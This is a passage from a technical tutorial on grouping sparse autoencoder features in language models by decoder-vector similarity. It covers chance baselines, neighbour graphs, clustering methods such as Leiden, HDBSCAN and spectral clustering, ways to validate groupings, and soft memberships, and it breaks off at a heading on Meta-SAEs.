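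The choice between decoder and encoder vectors often makes little difference. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched features in one of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs to features in a newly trained SAE. Most pairs with similar decoder vectors also had similar encoder vectors, while a smaller group had different matches in the two spaces. However, these matches were between two dictionaries, and one may contain a copy of a feature in the other. Within a single dictionary, decoder and encoder neighbours may agree less often.

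### What chance produces

Whether a cosine of 0.2 is meaningful depends on how large the cosines between unrelated vectors tend to be. Suppose that all $F$ decoder vectors point in independent random directions. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with any other vector is the other vector's first entry. The squares of a vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 2{,}304$ this is 1/48, or about 0.02, the typical cosine mentioned earlier.

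A feature's nearest neighbour is the best of many candidates, so its cosine will be much higher than that. In this many dimensions the cosines follow a bell curve closely, and the chance that one exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ candidates, the expected number above $t$ is $F e^{-dt^2/2}$, which falls to one at

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For 65,536 features this is 0.10, though the typical best match is nearer 0.09 because the approximation leaves out a factor that makes high cosines rarer. Applying the same reasoning to all $F^2/2$ pairs gives about $\sqrt{4\ln F/d}$ for the closest pair in the dictionary.

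| Random vectors, $F$ = 65,536 and $d$ = 2,304 | Formula | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for one pair | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 0.02 |
| Best match for one feature | $\sqrt{2\ln F/d}$ | 0.10 |
| Closest pair in the dictionary | $\sqrt{4\ln F/d}$ | 0.14 |
| Conservative bound | $\sqrt{12\ln F/d}$ | 0.24 |

Liu and colleagues used the conservative bound in the last row. It comes from *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and derives the bound from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections. The lemma limits the probability that any pair of random vectors exceeds the bound to about $2/F$, here 1 in 33,000, but the true probability is far lower. *Llama Scope* also reports a simulation with 32,768 and 131,072 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The closest pairs had similarities of only 0.09 and 0.10, compared with bounds of 0.174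 and 0.186. The formula $\sqrt{4\ln F/d}$ gives 0.10 and 0.11.

In these formulas, $F$ is the number of candidates searched. Liu and colleagues looked for neighbours only among the features that already had high activation scores. With a pool of 2,000 candidates, the best random match for one feature would have a similarity of about 0.08.

### Why real dictionaries are not random

Real decoder vectors cover the available dimensions less evenly than random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measures this with a ratio that equals 1 when coverage is perfectly even. Seven random dictionaries scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 published matrices (24 SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from a language model) scored higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. For ten layers of one small model, the paper also compares SAEs trained on the real model with SAEs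 trained by the same recipe on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the random copy scored at most 1.0065, and those for the real model scored higher in every layer. Most of the unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model has learned rather than from SAE training.

The ratio does not measure how similar neighbours are. A dictionary made of several copies of the same set of perpendicular vectors would score exactly 1, even though every feature in it has a perfect duplicate. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measures the cosines between features and their nearest neighbours in Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They were well above what random vectors would give, though few were extremely high.

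Some of that excess can come from a direction that the whole dictionary shares. If features $i$ and $j$ have cosines $m_i$ and $m_j$ with the shared direction, and the rest of their vectors have a cosine of $r_{ij}$ with each other, then

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j) = m_i m_j + \sqrt{1-m_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-m_j^2}\;r_{ij}$$

Two features that each have a cosine of 0.4 with the shared direction will have a cosine of 0.16 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. This is higher than the cosine between the closest pair in a random dictionary.

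In the running example, suppose that A and D each have a cosine of 0.4 with the shared direction, B has 0.2, and C, which fires on nearly everything, has 0.7. The shared direction accounts for 0.16 of the 0.50 cosine between A and D. Removing it leaves a cosine of (0.50 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about 0.40, so A and D stay linked. The shared direction accounts for 0.28 of the 0.30 cosine between A and C, and removing it leaves a cosine of 0.03. C looked like a neighbour of A and D only because of the shared direction.

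Zhang and Wang's angles suggest that the mean activation, the most obvious candidate for a shared direction, matters little for most features. A typical decoder vector at 94° to the mean has a cosine of −0.07 with it, so the mean direction adds only 0.005 to the cosine similarity between two such vectors. Other shared directions are possible, and we can test for them by scaling all the decoder vectors to length 1 and averaging them. The squared length of the result equals the average cosine over all pairs, including each feature paired with itself. Random vectors would give about $1/F$, or 0.000015, so an average cosine of 0.01 would be clear evidence of a shared direction.

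Uneven coverage also raises the similarity expected by chance. If the vectors were spread evenly over 500 dimensions instead of 2,304, the similarity of a feature's best random match would rise from 0.10 to 0.21. A fairer baseline is to draw $F$ random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real decoder vectors, scale them to length 1, and run the same neighbour search on them. This baseline is somewhat strict, because families of related features also shape the covariance.

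### Choosing k and a threshold

A fixed $k$ gives every feature the same number of neighbours, however many similar features it has. A fixed threshold lets the number vary, but may give a feature in a crowded region hundreds of edges. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) combines the two for an SAE with 65,536 features, linking each feature to its $k$ nearest neighbours and then removing the links below a threshold. With $k = 1$ and a threshold of 0.24, the running example keeps the A–D link and C's link to A, and B has no neighbours. Removing the shared direction first also eliminates C's link.

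*Llama Scope* notes that no principled threshold exists and warns that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity of meaning. The features that Liu and colleagues found for making text less toxic illustrate both points. The descriptions below are shortened automatic labels.

| Selected feature | Neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and negative emotions | 0.20 |
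| Strong frustration or anger | Negative reactions to people or ideas | 0.19 |
| Vulgar sexual expressions | Frustration or dissatisfaction | 0.28 |
| Differing values in relationships | Technical errors in programming | 0.44 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation marking pauses or tone | 0.44 |

A threshold of 0.24 would remove both neighbours of the anger feature, which are clearly related to it, but keep the links from relationships to programming errors and from medical tests to punctuation. All five cosines are higher than random vectors would produce, so the unrelated-looking pairs probably have something in common, such as a shared direction or a function that the labels miss. Automatic labels can also be wrong. The search covered only high-scoring features, so the anger feature may have closer neighbours outside that set.

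The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Zhang and Wang treat two features as redundant at a cosine of 0.7, and redundancy is a much stronger claim than similarity beyond chance.

The best way to choose $k$ is by performance on the task. Liu and colleagues varied $k$, the number of neighbours per selected feature, from 3 to 12. The average cosine stayed above 0.24 in nearly all of that range, but steering success did not keep rising, which they attribute to less relevant features diluting the effect. They therefore chose $k$ separately for each task on validation data. To check that similarity itself was useful, they also replaced the neighbours with random features from the same high-scoring pool. On the detoxification task in Gemma-2-2B, real neighbours gave success rates 2.0 to 6.1 percentage points higher than random ones, depending on the scoring method. The gain over the ordinary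 ranking was again small.

Feature splitting suggests a lower limit on $k$. San Francisco split into eleven features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, so each has ten siblings, and a list of five neighbours must leave out at least half of them. The lists take little storage, so it makes sense to compute lists of 50 once, keep the cosines, and try smaller values of $k$ and different thresholds later. The cosines can also be used as weights. Liu and colleagues scaled each neighbour's steering strength by its cosine with the nearest selected feature, which beat treating neighbours equally in 10 of 12 comparisons on average.

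### Hubs, isolated features, duplicates and opposites

Some features appear on far more nearest-neighbour lists than others. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes an extreme case with token vectors. The tokens nearest the average token vector were also nearest to almost everything, so the 100 closest tokens were much the same for every feature vector. The remedy was to divide each token's cosine distance from the feature by its cosine distance from the average, which pushes such tokens down the list.

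Decoder vectors can have the same problem. A feature's average cosine with the whole dictionary is the dot product of its unit decoder vector with the mean of all the unit decoder vectors, so the features closest to that mean are the likely hubs. Researchers can find them by counting how many neighbour lists each feature appears on. The average is always $k$. With $k = 10$ and 65,536 random vectors, hardly any would appear on more than about 30 lists, so a feature that appears on 500 is a hub. In the running example, C is the likely hub. Removing the shared direction addresses the cause. Keeping only mutual edges limits the effect, because even a hub can then have at most $k$ edges. Hubs matter most when researchers cut the graph into groups, because a single hub can join unrelated groups.

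B has no close neighbours. Its best match is C, with a similarity of 0.14, and after the shared direction is removed its best match is A, at 0.01. A fixed-length neighbour list still gives B a neighbour, which a researcher might mistake for a variant of the same concept. It is better to leave B with no edges and treat its isolation as a finding. How crowded a feature's neighbourhood is may also help predict whether the feature reappears after retraining.

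Near-duplicate decoder vectors need a separate check. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that in some Gemma Scope SAEs, 10 to 100 features had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. The researchers looked further at one SAE, which had about 262,000 features, and found that all these neighbours were dead on a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live features fired on single digits or letters. The researchers suspect that the SAE once used both features in each pair, and that further training made one of them dead to improve sparsity. Dropping dead features before building the graph removes these pairs.

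Live duplicates can fill the neighbour lists. In SAEs with 65,536 features for a tiny one-layer story-writing model, Zhang and Wang counted about 1.3 million pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 99% of those pairs were between features in the most dominant quarter, which account for the largest share of total activation. When features clump together like this, all ten nearest neighbours of a feature may be near-copies, leaving out related but distinct features. These SAEs were an extreme case, but across all the SAEs in the study, features in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.6 times as many links of this strength as the average active feature. One solution is to treat each clump as a single point before choosing the $k$ nearest. The original features should stay on record, since near-copies can fire on different tokens, as the features for "the" and "whose" did.

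A list of the highest cosines never includes opposite vectors, although they may be closely related. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE may need two features to represent both ends of one scale. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports experiments on artificial data that suggest SAEs often do this. They used about two features per dimension when the strength of the signal varied. A search for the lowest cosines finds such pairs, and by symmetry the same chance levels apply with a minus sign. Ranking by absolute cosine would mix these pairs with ordinary neighbours. They should have their own label, because steering with equal amounts of two opposite features would cancel out.

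### Reading a neighbourhood

A list of feature numbers and cosines is hard to interpret without descriptions of the features. Many researchers get these from Neuronpedia, a public website that gives automatic labels for SAE features and the texts that activate them most. Liu and colleagues looked up their features there and listed each selected feature with its neighbours, their labels and cosines. The activating texts are worth reading as well as the labels, especially when two neighbouring features make an odd pair, such as medical tests and punctuation.

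Templeton and colleagues published an interactive map made with UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions that is designed to keep close neighbours together. Near a feature for immunology, one cluster concerns people with weakened immune systems. Features for specific diseases and then immune responses lie in one direction from that cluster, and features for antibodies and vaccines lie in another. Features for legal and social immunity form a separate cluster farther away. The features around one for inner conflict don't form such clean clusters, though those for balancing trade-offs are far from those for guilt and reluctance.

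A map like this is good for exploring, but two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances between vectors with thousands of entries. Two features that look close on the map may have only a modest cosine similarity, so the stored list is the right place to check whether they are neighbours.

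## Cutting the graph into separate groups

A hard grouping assigns each feature to at most one group. It turns a dictionary of 65,536 features into a few thousand sets that researchers can label, ablate or steer as units. The methods differ mainly in how they treat features that lie between groups and features that have no close neighbours.

### Connected components and chaining

The simplest method removes every edge whose cosine similarity is below a threshold. Each connected component of the remaining graph becomes a group, so two features are in the same group if edges link them directly or through other features.

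Components can group features that have little in common. Suppose the running example has a fifth feature, E, whose cosine is 0.50 with D, 0.05 with A, and 0 with B and C. At a threshold of 0.4, only the edges A–D and D–E remain, so A, D and E form one group, although A and E are nearly perpendicular. Statisticians call this chaining. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, so three such links can span 180°, and a group of four features can contain two that point in opposite directions.

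Real dictionaries contain features like D. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) linked features of a small SAE to features of a larger one when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, and treated each connected set as a unit. Some features in the larger SAE were close to several in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine those features.

A stricter rule, complete linkage, requires every pair in a group to pass the threshold. D can then join A or E but not both, and the cosines here give no reason to prefer either. Graded membership avoids that choice by letting D belong partly to both groups.

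### Circles for days and months

Researchers sometimes want chaining. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that a model represents in two or more dimensions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Seven equally spaced directions in a plane are 51° apart, so each has a cosine of 0.62 with its two neighbours and −0.22 with those two steps away. A threshold of 0.5 joins all seven in a ring, while a threshold of 0.7 leaves them separate.

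The method works only if the SAE has learned many features for the circle. Two perpendicular features span the same plane, but no positive threshold would link them. Engels and colleagues argue that sparsity favours learning many features, because each input then needs only a few of them. On artificial data, an SAE with two features activated both for every point on a circle, while an SAE with ten features spread them around the circle and activated only some at a time.

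For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they took the connected components of a graph with two neighbours per feature and a threshold of 0.5. This gave about 2,700 groups of 2 to 1,000 features. To inspect a group, they ran text through the SAE, kept only the contributions of that group's features, and plotted the main directions of variation. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They looked through about 2,000 groups and found no other clear examples.

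For GPT-2 Small they used spectral clustering, which looks at all the similarities at once:

1. Put the pairwise similarities in a matrix $\mathbf{S}$ and the total of each row on the diagonal of a matrix $\mathbf{T}$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{T}^{-1/2}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{T}^{-1/2}$ that have the $g$ smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give each feature $g$ coordinates, which are its entries in those eigenvectors, and rescale them to length 1.
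4. Sort the features into $g$ groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $g$ centres and then moves the centres until they settle.

If the dictionary consisted of $g$ blocks with no similarity between them, all the features in a block would get identical coordinates. Real groups are less distinct, so k-means has to assign the borderline features. It also puts every feature in a group, including isolated ones such as B. The full similarity matrix makes the method computationally demanding, and Engels and colleagues found it difficult to run on the Mistral dictionary.

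They divided about 25,000 GPT-2 features into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500. Three groups contained circles, one each for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. They also ranked all 1,000 groups with two automatic tests. One measures whether the pattern could be two independent quantities plotted together. The other measures how many points fall in a narrow band around zero in some direction, as they would if the pattern mixed features that are rarely active together. The days group ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the two test scores differently left the days and years at similar ranks but moved the months to 105th, so the ranking can reduce the number of groups to inspect, but some inspection is still needed.

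The group for days, found by decoder similarity, also gave a plane that carries enough information to change a model's answer. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation vector to another day's position in this plane, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. At layer 8, the logit of the new answer then exceeded that of the original answer by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to these prompts. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the plane from clustering still gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted one gave none.

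### Communities in the graph

Community detection looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them. Leiden, a widely used algorithm, starts with each feature in its own group and moves features between groups whenever this improves an overall score. It then checks whether each group should split, treats the resulting groups as single nodes, and repeats. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) proved that Leiden's groups are always connected. In the paper's tests, up to 25% of the groups found by the older Louvain algorithm were badly connected, and up to 16% were disconnected.

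The choice of score matters more for a feature graph. The usual one, modularity, compares the links inside each group with the number expected in a random graph:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L_c$ is the number of links inside group $c$, $K_c$ is the sum of its members' link counts, and $m$ is the number of links in the graph. Merging two groups joined by a single link raises $Q$ if the product of their $K$ values is below $2m$. A graph of 65,536 features with ten links each has $2m$ = 655,360. Two groups of 80 features each have $K$ values of 800, and the product is 640,000, so one link between them is enough to merge them. The eleven San Francisco features would merge with almost any small group they linked to. *Correlation-based feature selection to identify functional dynamics in proteins* (2022) attributes this to an assumption that any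 node could link to any other, which is unrealistic in a large graph.

The constant Potts model avoids the problem by charging a fixed price $\gamma$ for every pair of features in a group:

$$Q=\sum_{i<j\ \text{in the same group}}(A_{ij}-\gamma)$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if features $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise. Merging two groups of eleven features adds 121 pairs, so at $\gamma$ = 0.05 the merger is justified only if at least seven links connect the groups, however large the dictionary is.

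The same score determines whether chained features stay in one group. A, D and E together have two links among three pairs, so they score 2 − 3γ. Grouping A with D and leaving E alone scores 1 − γ. The chain therefore stays whole if γ is below 0.5 and breaks if it is above. When it breaks, {A, D} and {D, E} score the same, so the random order in which Leiden visits the features can decide whether D is grouped with A or E. Using the cosines as link weights would resolve many such ties in a real graph, but not the tie in this example.

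*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) applies Leiden to a graph of GPT-2 Small features, with links based on co-activation across layers. In the communities it illustrates, features from the same layer have decoder cosines of at least 0.75, although the algorithm did not use decoder vectors. This suggests that co-activation and decoder similarity can produce the same groups, but the paper illustrates too few communities to show how often they do.

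### Density clustering and the features it leaves out

HDBSCAN treats groups as dense regions and leaves features in sparse regions ungrouped, labelling them noise. It takes 1 minus the cosine as the distance between two features, and each feature's distance to its $n$-th nearest neighbour as its core distance. The effective distance between features $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\max\big(\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ 1-\cos(a,b)\big)$$

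The algorithm links features in order of effective distance and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of densities. With $n$ = 2, the core distances of A, D and E are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.95. The effective distance is therefore 0.70 between A and D and 0.95 between D and E, although both pairs have a cosine of 0.50. E is in a sparse region, so it joins the chain much later, if at all.

In an informal trial in 2024, a team ran HDBSCAN on decoder vectors from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Some of the groups were easy to interpret. One contained 17 features for compass directions, another had five for different senses of "side", and a third combined the days of the week with "yesterday". But the team chose these examples by hand, and HDBSCAN left most features ungrouped. Its best result was to group about 35% of the features in one GPT-2 layer, and it labelled more than 90% as noise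 in every Gemma layer.

That result is consistent with *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, which found few very close neighbours in Gemma Scope dictionaries. There are therefore few dense regions to find. "Noise" here means only that a feature has no dense neighbourhood. Feature B would get this label even though it fires only on the task text.

Researchers sometimes reduce the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP before clustering, which makes dense regions stand out and usually leaves fewer features ungrouped. UMAP creates some of that density itself, because it links every feature to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and adjusts for local distances. It can therefore pull B towards C even though their cosine is only 0.14, and HDBSCAN may then return a tight group that does not exist among the original vectors.

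UMAP can also separate real neighbours. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) shows two features for music albums that are each other's nearest neighbours in the full space but lie apart on the map. Researchers who use UMAP first should repeat it with different seeds and neighbour counts.

Features can form groups even when a map shows no visible clusters. For SAEs trained on models of single cells, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports UMAP plots with no structure and a mean decoder cosine of 0.0007, and concludes that the vectors are spread almost evenly. But with 4,608 features, each could have six neighbours at a cosine of 0.5, and the mean would still be below 0.0007 if all other cosines averaged zero.

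### A group as a shared subspace

The members of a group can share a subspace without being variants of one direction. In the ring of days, that subspace is a plane. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane average to zero, so steering with the group's average decoder vector would not favour any day. A researcher would have to choose a direction within the plane.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) explains why an SAE might use many features for one plane. If only one feature can be active at a time, covering every direction in the plane takes 16 lines for an error of at most 10% of the vector's length, and 158 lines for an error of at most 1%. Two perpendicular features could reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly if both were active, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. To represent the vector (1, 1),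 they need activations that add up to 2, while a single feature along the diagonal needs only 1.41. The paper proves that under this kind of penalty, adding such a feature lowers the loss even when the original pair already spans the plane. The proof assumes the best possible activations for each input and does not cover SAEs that fix the number of active features.

They also measured how compact decoder groups are in published SAEs. They grouped features by spectral clustering for GPT-2 and by connected components at a cosine of at least 0.5 for Mistral-7B. For each group of more than three features, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation among its decoder vectors. The median ratio of group size to dimensions was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B.

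Even unrelated features would have a ratio above 1, because the count ignores a fifth of the variation. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length vary equally in $n-1$ dimensions. Capturing 80% of the variation takes $0.8(n-1)$ dimensions, rounded up, which gives ratios between 1.25 and 1.5 for groups of more than three. The typical GPT-2 group is clearly more compact than this, but the typical Mistral group is only slightly more so. Near-copies with small unrelated differences would also score between 1.25 and 1.5, since subtracting the mean removes what they have in common. A low ratio is therefore not enough to tell a group of near-copies from an arbitrary one. Doing so also requires the average cosine within the group.

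The medians suggest that decoder groups often share a subspace, but usually one with more than two dimensions. A group may also cover only part of a concept. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 Mistral SAE features that respond to month names. The 12 that contribute most to representing the months supplied only 28% of the 77 features' total activation on month names.

Their alternative is to learn the groups during training, giving each group several decoder vectors that switch on and off together. On GPT-2, a classifier using one group of six vectors identified which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, with 86.2% accuracy. The best result with up to six ordinary features was 68.9%. The grouped SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, and automatic descriptions of its groups were less accurate at predicting when those groups were active. These results support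 using subspaces as units of analysis but do not show that clustering an existing dictionary finds the same subspaces.

Positions between the members of a group may have no meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very late" on a given day shifts Mistral's representation towards the next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The model's later layers were less sensitive to small changes near the seven days than between them. The plane helps identify the day, but the evidence favours seven separate states over a continuous scale.

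### Checking a grouping

Every method here can produce groups from random vectors at some setting, so a neat example is weak evidence. Engels and colleagues tested their Mistral method by varying its settings and measuring how well any resulting group matched the original group for days, using Jaccard similarity (the number of features the two groups share divided by the number of distinct features across both). Changing the number of neighbours made little difference. Low thresholds merged all the features into one group and high thresholds put each feature in its own group, but the group for days persisted over a fairly wide range of thresholds between them.

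The same measure can compare groups from runs with different random seeds. If one run of Leiden gives {A, D} and another gives {D, E}, the groups share one feature out of three, a similarity of 0.33. Results from Leiden, k-means and UMAP usually depend on the seed, but connected components don't. Ten runs are enough to show which pairs of features stay together and which groups change with the seed.

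Any count of groups should be reported with the share of features left ungrouped and the size of the largest group. The 2024 trial would look much more successful if it had reported only its interpretable clusters. Spectral clustering assigns every feature to a group, so the number of features that have a low cosine similarity with the rest of their group is more useful there than the ungrouped share.

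In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) clustered 16,384 decoder vectors from a Gemma-2-9B SAE and looked for groups whose combined output formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape could represent a mixture of several states, like first-, second- and third-person text. For comparison, he also divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes. Thirteen real groups and three random ones passed the geometric screening. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, a split at least this favourable to the real groups would occur about 1% of the time.

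Later tests separated the real groups from the random ones less clearly. Steering scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 for the real groups tested and from 0.15 to 0.36 for the random ones. Levinson also tested whether a position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature. Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of the three random groups did. But if five of the 16 groups had passed by chance, there would still be a 29% probability that all three random groups failed. Including many more random groups would make this test stronger.

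Groups formed by cosine similarity will always have a higher average cosine similarity than random groups, so that comparison is too easy. A fairer test uses something the grouping method did not use, such as the features' effects on the output. It also helps to run the whole method on the covariance-matched random vectors described earlier and count the groups it finds.

Labels need a similar safeguard, because people and language models can find a theme in almost any list. Levinson had one language model label each corner of a shape in 20 separate rounds, and had a second model use the labels to classify text the first had not seen. Five of the 13 real groups failed to reach the required accuracy on at least two corners.

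A simple blind test for ordinary groups is to show a labeller the activating texts of five members and one outsider, and ask for the odd one out. A labeller who guesses will be right one time in six. The outsider should fire about as often as the members, and some of the tests should use random groups as a control. Choosing the outsider from a neighbouring group makes the test harder and shows whether the boundary between the two groups is meaningful.

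## Using graded instead of all-or-nothing groups

A soft group gives each feature a degree of membership, so in the running example, D can belong partly to A's group and partly to E's.

### Why one feature can belong to several groups

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives a simple example. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn one feature for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one per combination. This makes the activations sparser, because a blue square activates only one feature.

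If the six underlying directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" feature has a cosine of 0.5 with "blue circle" and "red square", and 0 with "red circle". Grouping the nine features by colour or by shape fits these cosines equally well, so a hard method has to discard one of the patterns. Connected components at a threshold just below 0.5 would put all nine in a single group. With soft groups, "blue square" can belong to both a blue group and a square group.

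Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, trained an SAE that can link a feature to any number of broader "parent" features. In Gemma-2-2B, 7,091 of 30,720 features had at least one parent, and nearly two-thirds of the features had no links. Under the paper's fairly strict criteria for links, having more than one parent was common among features with parents (1,670, or 24%), but these made up only about 5% of the dictionary.

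One feature in that study fired on references to appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents fired on appellate expressions, on forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on parties to a case. On new text, the three parents together matched the feature's contribution with a score of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match. The best pair scored 0.45 and the best single parent 0.25, so assigning the feature to only one parent would lose more than half the fit. The researchers chose this example because its vocabulary was readable, so it may be clearer than most.

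### Similarity-weighted neighbourhoods

The simplest soft group starts from a chosen feature $c$ and includes its $k$ nearest neighbours, each with its cosine as its weight:

$$u_{ic} = \begin{cases}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_c) & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The chosen feature has a weight of 1. Neighbourhoods can overlap, and a feature's weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. For example, D can have a weight of 0.50 in both A's and E's neighbourhoods, while the isolated feature B has a low weight in every neighbourhood but its own.

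A larger $k$ makes the groups less distinct by adding weaker matches. With $k = 1$, A's neighbourhood contains only D. Raising $k$ to 2 adds C at 0.30, and raising it to 3 adds B at 0.09, which is about what a feature's best match would be among random vectors. Across a dictionary, the average feature appears in $k$ neighbourhoods, so going from 10 to 50 neighbours creates five times as many memberships. Most of the new memberships are weak, but they can add up, since forty neighbours at 0.1 have the same total weight as eight at 0.5.

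### Memberships that sum to one

To divide a feature's task score among groups without counting any of it twice, its memberships have to sum to one. Let $s_{ig}$ be the average cosine between feature $i$ and the members of group $g$. Simple normalisation divides each positive similarity by their total:

$$u_{ig} = \frac{\max(s_{ig},0)}{\sum_h \max(s_{ih},0)} \qquad\qquad S_g = \sum_i u_{ig}\,\Delta\bar f_i$$

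The second formula gives the group's score, here from mean differences.

Suppose A forms a group by itself and E shares a group with a sixth feature, F, whose cosine with D is 0.40. D's similarity is then 0.50 to A's group and 0.45 to E's, so its memberships are 0.53 and 0.47, and its score of 0.06 splits into about 0.032 and 0.028. A hard rule gives A's group all 0.06. If D's similarity to E's group were 0.51, the hard rule would give the whole score to E's group, while the soft share of A's group would fall only from 0.032 to 0.030.

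The same memberships can determine how much of each feature to ablate. Ablating A's group would remove all of A's contribution and 53% of D's. But removing 53% of D's contribution may not have 53% of the effect of removing all of it, because the output often responds nonlinearly.

The softmax function gives more control over how evenly a feature spreads:

$$u_{ig} = \frac{e^{s_{ig}/\tau}}{\sum_h e^{s_{ih}/\tau}}$$

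A high temperature $\tau$ makes memberships nearly equal, and a temperature near zero gives all membership to the closest group. *Dissimilarity Mixture Autoencoder for Deep Clustering* (2020) uses the same function with distances in place of similarities. The table shows how D's membership divides between the two groups, and how this changes after adding 998 more groups with zero similarity to D.

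| Temperature | A's group | E's group | A's group, of 1,000 | E's group, of 1,000 | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 38% | 12% | 7% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 27% | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the split looks sensible with two groups, but with 1,000 groups most of D belongs to unrelated groups. A researcher can either choose a temperature that suits the number of groups or apply the formula only to each feature's two or three closest groups.

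Fuzzy c-means learns the groups as well as the memberships. Stamatelis and Koutroumbas (2026), in *A Generalized Sparse Fuzzy Clustering Framework with Automated Cluster Cardinality Estimation Ability*, start from its standard objective, which is to minimise

$$J = \sum_i\sum_g u_{ig}^{\,q}\,D_{ig} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_g u_{ig} = 1$$

Here $D_{ig}$ is the distance from feature $i$ to the centre of group $g$, and $q > 1$ is the fuzzifier, which plays a similar role to temperature. At the minimum, $q\,u_{ig}^{\,q-1}D_{ig}$ is the same for every group, so $u_{ig}$ is proportional to $D_{ig}^{-1/(q-1)}$. The algorithm alternates between updating the memberships and the centres.

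If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, D is 0.50 from A's group and 0.55 from E's. With $q = 2$, the usual choice, D's memberships in these groups are 0.52 and 0.48. Adding 998 groups at a distance of 1 from D reduces its membership in A's group to 0.002. With $q = 1.05$, that membership is 0.87 with or without the extra groups.

*Fuzzy e-Means* (2026) reports a similar problem on four sets of real embedding vectors, where $q = 2$ was too high to keep the clusters distinct. The study used values of 1.03 to 1.05 instead. The groups remained soft at the chosen settings, with an average largest membership of 0.53 to 0.91 across the main benchmark. None of these tests used SAE decoder vectors, but those also have many dimensions, so $q = 2$ is a risky default for them too.

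In the extreme case, which *Spectrally Tuned Bandwidth Selection for Kernel Fuzzy Relational Clustering* (2026) calls uniform collapse, every point belongs equally to every group. A researcher can detect this by calculating the standard deviation of each feature's memberships and averaging the results over all features. The average is zero under uniform collapse.

When memberships must sum to one, even isolated features are fully assigned to groups. B has a cosine of 0.09 with A. If its cosine with E and F is 0, simple normalisation assigns B and its whole score of 0.30 to A's group. Stamatelis and Koutroumbas handle outliers by adding a dummy cluster to absorb them. If every feature in the example also had a fixed similarity of 0.20 to an "ungrouped" option, that option would take 69% of B's membership but only 17% of D's.

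They also add a penalty that sets weak memberships to exactly zero, because ordinary fuzzy clustering leaves every point with some membership in every cluster. Their example is an image with 50 line segments, where one pixel may lie on several segments but not on all 50. Similarly, a feature may combine a few concepts but is unlikely to combine a thousand.

### Meta-SAEs

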